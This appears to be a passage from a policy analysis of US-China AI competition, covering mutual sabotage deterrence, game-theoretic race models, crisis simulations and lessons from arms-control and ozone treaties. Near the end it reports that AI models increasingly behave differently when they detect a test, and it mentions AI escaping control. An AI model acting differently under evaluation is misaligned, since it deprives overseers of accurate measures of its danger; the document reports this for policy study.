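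Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work by multiplying the probabilities of three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which gives about 25% overall. Lowering each figure by ten points gives 15%, and raising each by ten points gives 39%. Even 39% is some way from the original paper's view that MAIM is the default outcome.

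### Visibility and triggers

A state can sabotage a rival's project in time only if it knows what the rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that intelligence services can watch chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

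False alarms could also start an unnecessary conflict. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service flags 90% of the real bids but also 10% of the harmless projects. Only about a third of its alarms would be real. The government could wait for better evidence, but if AI progress were fast, it might lose its last chance to act. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and so has a reason to attack first.

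Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They see inspections and agreed warning signs as ways to reduce the danger. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the problem, but the threat of sabotage could make the problem worse by giving states another reason to hide their projects.

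Even a state with good information has to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this decision with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, and a leading state could make sure that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer is to attack if a rival starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This trigger may be hard to recognise. METR estimates that AI was behind most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which puts the company somewhere between ordinary research and full automation. An outside observer would struggle to tell when it had reached full automation.

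The trigger might also come too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, stresses that deterrence needs a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone builds superintelligence. It warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states choose an earlier trigger if necessary.

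They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But shutting down a power grid is plainly hostile, whereas AI companies train new models as part of their normal business. China would have to persuade the United States to stop something it was already doing and making money from, which is usually harder than deterring an attack.

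### Escalation and credibility

Sabotage could lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that even a cyberattack on American AI was too risky. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack.

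Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think a state would learn a lot from its rival's response to mild sabotage, because a rival that ignored the sabotage, refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres would reveal its intentions. However, the rival might think the first attack revealed the attacker's intentions, and fortify its data centres out of fear.

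Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a different objection in an earlier RAND commentary. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well keep going. Suppose success is worth 10, a sabotaged project is worth −2 and stopping is worth 0. The state will continue if its chance of success is above one in six, so sabotage has to work more than about 83% of the time to deter it. If stopping instead brings a joint pause worth 5, sabotage has to work only about 42% of the time. The threat is therefore much more effective if the state making it also offers to pause.

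### A game in which both sides sabotage

Root models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. The following payoffs are invented but have the same structure.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 6 each | United States 2, China 7 |
| **United States sabotages** | United States 7, China 2 | 3 each |

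Both countries therefore choose sabotage and get 3 instead of 6.

Root finds that repetition, the prospect of AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike all strengthen the incentive to compete. Under the grim trigger, by contrast, repetition made restraint easier.

Repetition could fail to sustain cooperation because the threat of future punishment deters a state only if its victim will still be able to carry it out. Suppose, using the invented payoffs, that each round counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Permanent cooperation is then worth 60 to each country. If one country sabotages the other and both sabotage from then on, the first gets 34, so it should cooperate. But suppose a surprise attack might also give it permanent dominance, worth 10 a round from the next round on. If the chance of that is above about 41%, it does better by attacking.

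Root does find that cooperation on preventing the spread of dangerous AI could become possible when the analysis includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

### What people chose in a simulated crisis

RAND has also run tabletop exercises in which people act out such crises. Girven describes 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to about 13 players per run.

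In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which participants advise the US president. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

Participants often recommended investing more in AI and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity also wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

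Participants' preferred responses also depended on how much time they thought they had and whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China. They wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' definitions of AGI partly determined how much time they thought they had.

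This is some evidence that fear of being overtaken pushes people towards coercion, but it is weak evidence about lead time. Every group received the same 12-month warning, so the exercise can't show what they would have advised with five years. If the six runs were of average size, only about 80 people took part. All of them were on the American side, and none faced real consequences. People who already favoured a tough policy may also have been quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. Girven says the series is meant for preparation, not prediction. RAND could test the effect of lead time by giving some groups 12 months and others 60.

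### Whether faster development would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues that a long wait for AGI could itself be dangerous, although all of the above suggests that a longer lead time is better. The danger is that governments know a powerful technology is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the dangerous period, provided governments could follow each other's progress through test results and the scale of computing. Once AGI existed, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

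Moving faster lowers the total risk only if it doesn't raise the annual risk too much. A 2% annual chance of a disastrous miscalculation would add up to 33% over 20 years but only 10% over five. If racing to finish in five years raises the annual chance to 8%, the total is 34%, about the same as taking 20 years at 2%.

Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed does raise the risk. Competition has already led AI companies to cut outside testing of new models, in some cases from many months to weeks or days. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. He also expects governments to face more crises because they will have less time to understand each change.

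The two also expect different lead times. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, little of the uncertain period is left to shorten.

Kreps's argument also depends at least as much on openness as on speed, and she acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival conceals its own. The volume's editors think the outcome will probably depend on whether competition makes governments more secretive. If it does, a faster race would bring the dangers Brundage describes without the clarity Kreps hopes for.

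### Whether coercion helps or prevents agreement

A state that prepares to sabotage its rival may only want to protect itself, but the rival can't be sure, because cyber units would use the same access to enforce an agreement as to win a race. The rival then arms itself and hides its own projects, which leaves both states less secure. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Mazarr fears that MAIM would make each side scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

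Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. This runs into the commitment problem again, and he accepts that promises alone would not be enough. He would support them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and resilience. He also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps. If he is right, power would shift slowly enough to allow the kind of bargaining that a sudden shift rules out.

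Hendrycks and Khoja think that coercion can lead to agreement. They argue that wary states would not accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and have little reason to hurry into inspections until they are threatened. Gan's model offers some support. When a new race would be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to start one, a threat to disable a violator's project might preserve the agreement instead.

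These two approaches require opposite decisions about security. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, while Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain visible and vulnerable. As Delaney points out, someone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers. But weak security would also let rivals and criminals steal models.

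Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a more limited agreement that could make either approach safer. Leading states and companies would form a kind of cartel and adopt standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments paid more for compliant systems or barred other systems from their markets. A state could then worry less about a rival's commercial data centres, although a civilian project could still produce a superintelligence.

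The Cold War offers evidence for both views of coercion. In December 1979 NATO decided to place new missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate limits on such weapons. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in 1983. In 1987 it signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of missiles on both sides. The deployment gave NATO something to trade, but it also made the early 1980s more dangerous, and the treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

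That process took eight years. With a short lead time, governments could threaten sabotage almost at once, but they would need at least 16 months to start inspections, even on the well-prepared schedule described earlier. For most of that time, each would face the other's threats with no reliable way to show it was complying.

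## What early study of the risks changes

Governments can use the years before a crisis to learn things they would otherwise have to learn during one. Early study of AI can give them a shared estimate of the danger, knowledge of where the danger begins, tools for safety and verification, and information about their rivals' progress. Most of this makes agreement easier, but some of it can also make a race more dangerous.

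### A shared estimate of the danger

People are more willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe if they think it is likely. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with groups of six students, who each had €40. If a group gave up less than €120 in total, an average of €20 each, every member risked losing whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups paid enough when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

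The students all knew the risk, but governments have to estimate it and may reach different answers. In RAND's game, restraint depends on the government that puts the lower value on c, the cost of racing. A study that convinces only one government that the risk is high therefore does little to bring about an agreement, but it gives that government a reason to build defences. Study can also lower a government's estimate of the risk, which would give it less reason to hold back.

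### Where the danger begins

Knowing how bad a catastrophe would be may matter less than knowing what would set it off. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. If every student bought 15 chips, each came out €1.50 ahead.

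The students made non-binding proposals and pledges before buying chips. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both its size and the threshold, and all ten did when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of 20 groups bought enough to be sure of avoiding the loss. Four had a chance of avoiding it, at most 20%, but all four suffered it. When the loss was known, students who didn't know the threshold proposed more chips than those who did (166 on average against 152) but bought about half as many (77 against 151).

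A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Suppose a group has reached the bottom of the range in which the threshold may lie. If the range is 100 chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The buyer therefore has no reason to pay €1 for the chip, although the ten members together gain €2. If the range is ten chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by ten points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer alone. The chip is worth its €1 price to the buyer when the range is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8, chips wide.

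| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those in the 2012 paper and probably come from the same games. Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, as the range widened from ten chips to twenty. The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30% chance of escaping.

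According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people contribute more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when they know of no threshold. They do worse if they also don't know the odds, but early signs that others are willing to contribute help.

### From ten students to two states

The 15.8-chip limit grows with the size of the loss but doesn't depend on the number of players. If each student stood to lose €150, the limit would be about 158 chips, so even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough for cooperation. Governments that believed AI could destroy them might therefore hold back without knowing exactly where the danger began.

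However, a state that holds back may also give up far more than the few euros a student saved by buying no chips, because pushing ahead may give the state power over its rival. If the expensive chips had cost €10 each and the loss had stayed at €15, the limit would have been only 1.5 chips.

In the climate game, one player can also make up for another's shortfall, because only the total matters. With AI, if one state builds a system that escapes control, the other's caution may not protect it. But two states can watch each other more easily than ten can, and they can use inspections and penalties, which were not available to the students, who played only once.

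There may be no single point at which AI becomes dangerous. The same model can be safe with good safeguards and dangerous without them, so the limits on training in a treaty are partly guesses. Barrett and Dannenberg think that much of the uncertainty about climate thresholds will never go away, and they recommend changing countries' incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries outside it, so that staying out cost more than joining. An AI treaty might similarly deny advanced chips to countries that do not sign, though this would work better against smaller countries than against the two leading ones.

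### Did research bring about earlier treaties?

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes, ways of testing those beliefs and a policy they want to promote. It consisted of several factions of American scientists and strategists. Because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, leaders relied on the experts' theories to judge how one might start. The American government adopted some of these ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet Union.

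Studying a defence led at least one member of the network to support an agreement. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the 1957 Gaither study, which examined how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. In a passage Adler quotes, Wiesner recalled that the study had convinced him that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. He then turned to disarmament as a presidential adviser.

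The ideas took time to spread. Schelling published his theory of arms control in 1960, and as late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. By 1972 there were other reasons for a treaty. The Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and the American defence system was expensive, of doubtful value and unpopular in Congress. The experts probably influenced what the treaty covered more than whether there was one, because few people would have thought of banning a defence without their theory.

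Research played a clearer part in protecting the ozone layer. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, whose research showed that chemicals called CFCs could break down ozone. They published it in 1974, eleven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Governments therefore already knew the likely cause when the hole was reported, and they signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

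Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. In 1990, once the evidence was stronger, they replaced the original target of a 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Commercial interests also played a part. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had accepted the need for limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes.

Climate change is a counterexample. The United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and countries agreed in 2009 to aim for less than 2 °C of warming. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, the cuts those countries then pledged made it almost certain that they would miss the target. The main difference from ozone is probably cost, since fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs.

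Research can therefore help governments respond faster once they want to act, but it can't remove the large sacrifices an agreement may require. AI looks more like climate change in this respect, because governments expect large benefits from the thing they would be limiting. In the nuclear and ozone cases, a treaty followed the main ideas by 12 or 13 years, and research on arms control for AI is already older than that.

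### When knowing more makes a race worse

Governments that know how advanced their rivals are can plan defences and check that others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge may also lead them to take more risks. In the paper's model, each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds AI first and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rival, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

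If both teams know each other's capabilities, the winner sets its safety at its capability lead divided by e, capped at 1. With e at 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk of disaster, because a more careful choice would let its rival overtake. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it sets its safety at x/(1 + e), also capped at 1. A strong team is then careful even when its rival is close behind. The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

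| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare their models on dozens of tests, so that ignorance has largely gone. Governments can still influence how much they know about each other, and more knowledge helps in one row of the table and hurts in two.

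In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is how decisive the race is. If m is 1, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning and an advantage of 0.5 gives 62%. If m is 6, the chances are 65% and 95%.

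In the main example, where e is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. Two states that discover they are almost equal have a strong reason to cut corners in a decisive race, because a tiny advantage settles it, but would gain little by doing so in a less decisive one. States that discover they are far apart both have less reason to cut corners, and when m is low this effect outweighs the danger from states that find they are close.

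Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers work out which steps lead to success. If that is true of AI, governments can compare capabilities more safely while transformative AI is still far off. An agreement needs the most information when transformative AI is close, which is also when sharing that information with rivals is most dangerous if the agreement fails. But secrecy makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

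The historical evidence for these effects is mixed. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race that better information might have prevented. But by 1961 Washington knew that the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Learning this did not stop the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

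Knowing the gap between rivals can also help a government judge whether a deal is possible. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap lies within a certain range. A government that misjudged the gap could offer such a deal when it could not last, or miss the period when it could work.

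### Discovering the prize

Research on a danger can also reveal how valuable the technology is or how soon it could be built. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed, a bomb began to look achievable. American scientists started to conceal their work, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4% of US GDP.

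Scientists on the Manhattan Project also studied its dangers. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more calculations before a test. The team found this very unlikely and went ahead, though some members stayed worried. Better information about Germany's progress might have slowed them more. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

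Tests of dangerous AI capabilities have the same double effect. If a government learns that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, it has a reason to limit such models and a reason to want one. Test results are more likely to encourage restraint if they also show that the developer can't reliably control the model.

### Safety research as a treaty term

Countries can also write safety research into an agreement. In Gan's example, a pause can hold until month 18.9 if the two countries only stop developing more capable AI. It can hold until month 25.5 if the follower also has to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify that it does.

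In Gan's wider model, matched research during a 36-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk that the agreement game assumes when both countries comply, reducing it to 6.8%. Each country's payoff from complying then rises from 2.5 to about 2.6. This makes a breakout slightly less tempting and lets the countries afford more monitoring, so the shortest response window at which the agreement holds (the critical window) falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

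Inspecting the research would also raise the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than before if the increase is less than 27%.

The extra 6.6 months depend heavily on applying the cut in risk as a proportion. In the wider model, the risk falls by only 0.7 percentage points. Each percentage point cut adds about two months to the agreement, so the same 0.7-point fall in the game would add about a month and a half.

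Gan also assumes that the research reduces risk only while both countries comply, and that a follower that breaks out returns to its old safety programme. But the follower would keep what it had learned from the research. Suppose the research cut every risk in the game by 32%, including the risks of a breakout and a race. Racing would then be worth 1.38 to each country instead of 1, and a successful breakout would be worth 3.52 instead of 3.2. The critical window would rise to about 12.6 months. Since the response window is only 12 months at the start, the agreement could not hold at all.

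Shared safety methods can reduce both the danger of a race and the incentive to cooperate. Both countries would still be safer in a race than they were before, so this is no reason to avoid safety research. Research that is useful only under an agreement, such as better ways to verify a pause, doesn't weaken the incentive to cooperate.

### What has to start early

Governments with little lead time have to choose which research to do first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can leave some problems for advanced AI to solve, but not those that arrive before such AI does or that take a long time to fix. Its examples of work that can't wait include agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow-moving institutions. The paper also recommends that decision-makers learn about the issues in advance, so that they need less time to catch up in a crisis. It cites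 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been given only 24 hours to decide.

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord described a trade-off between working on a risk early and working on it late. People who work on it shortly before it arrives can see it more clearly and so waste less effort, but those who start early can influence the direction of a field and help it grow. If every researcher trains one more every three years, someone who starts nine years before the risk arrives will have built a field of eight by then, compared with a field of two for someone who starts three years before.

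The value of early technical research depends on the lead time and on how much of the research applies to the first transformative system. Suppose one year of studying that system teaches as much as five years of studying earlier models, and the leader can pause for one year before using it. With ten years of lead time, early research contributes twice as much as the pause, or the same amount if half of it doesn't apply. With two years, it contributes at most two-fifths as much. A government with so little time might do more for safety by ensuring the pause happens.

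Work on verification hardware should start early because the hardware takes years to develop and spread. Governments should also start early on training inspectors and agreeing how to measure capabilities, since both sides need to trust the measurements before much depends on them. More of the work on a particular system's weaknesses can wait until the system exists. The exact limits in a treaty can also wait, provided governments have agreed on how to set them.

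### What official assessments supply in 2026

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared official estimate of the danger. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote its second edition, which came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed it. The United States had backed the first edition but did not back the second.

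The report collects evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards without recommending policies. It gives governments a common set of facts, but the experts disagree on the probability of losing control of AI. It also warns that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. That makes it harder to find out where danger begins, and knowing this mattered most in the threshold experiments.

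Government institutes supply more direct measurements, such as the British AI Security Institute's estimates of the gap in cyber capabilities between open-weight and closed models. The American institute, CAISI, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. Such results help defenders judge how long they have before a capability spreads. Each side can also learn from them how close the race is, and that knowledge can be dangerous when the gap is small.

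Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of these institutes in November 2024, with the United States as a member but not China. Washington and Beijing could use their new AI dialogue to agree on tests they both trust. Each would then have to decide how much of its own progress to let the other see.
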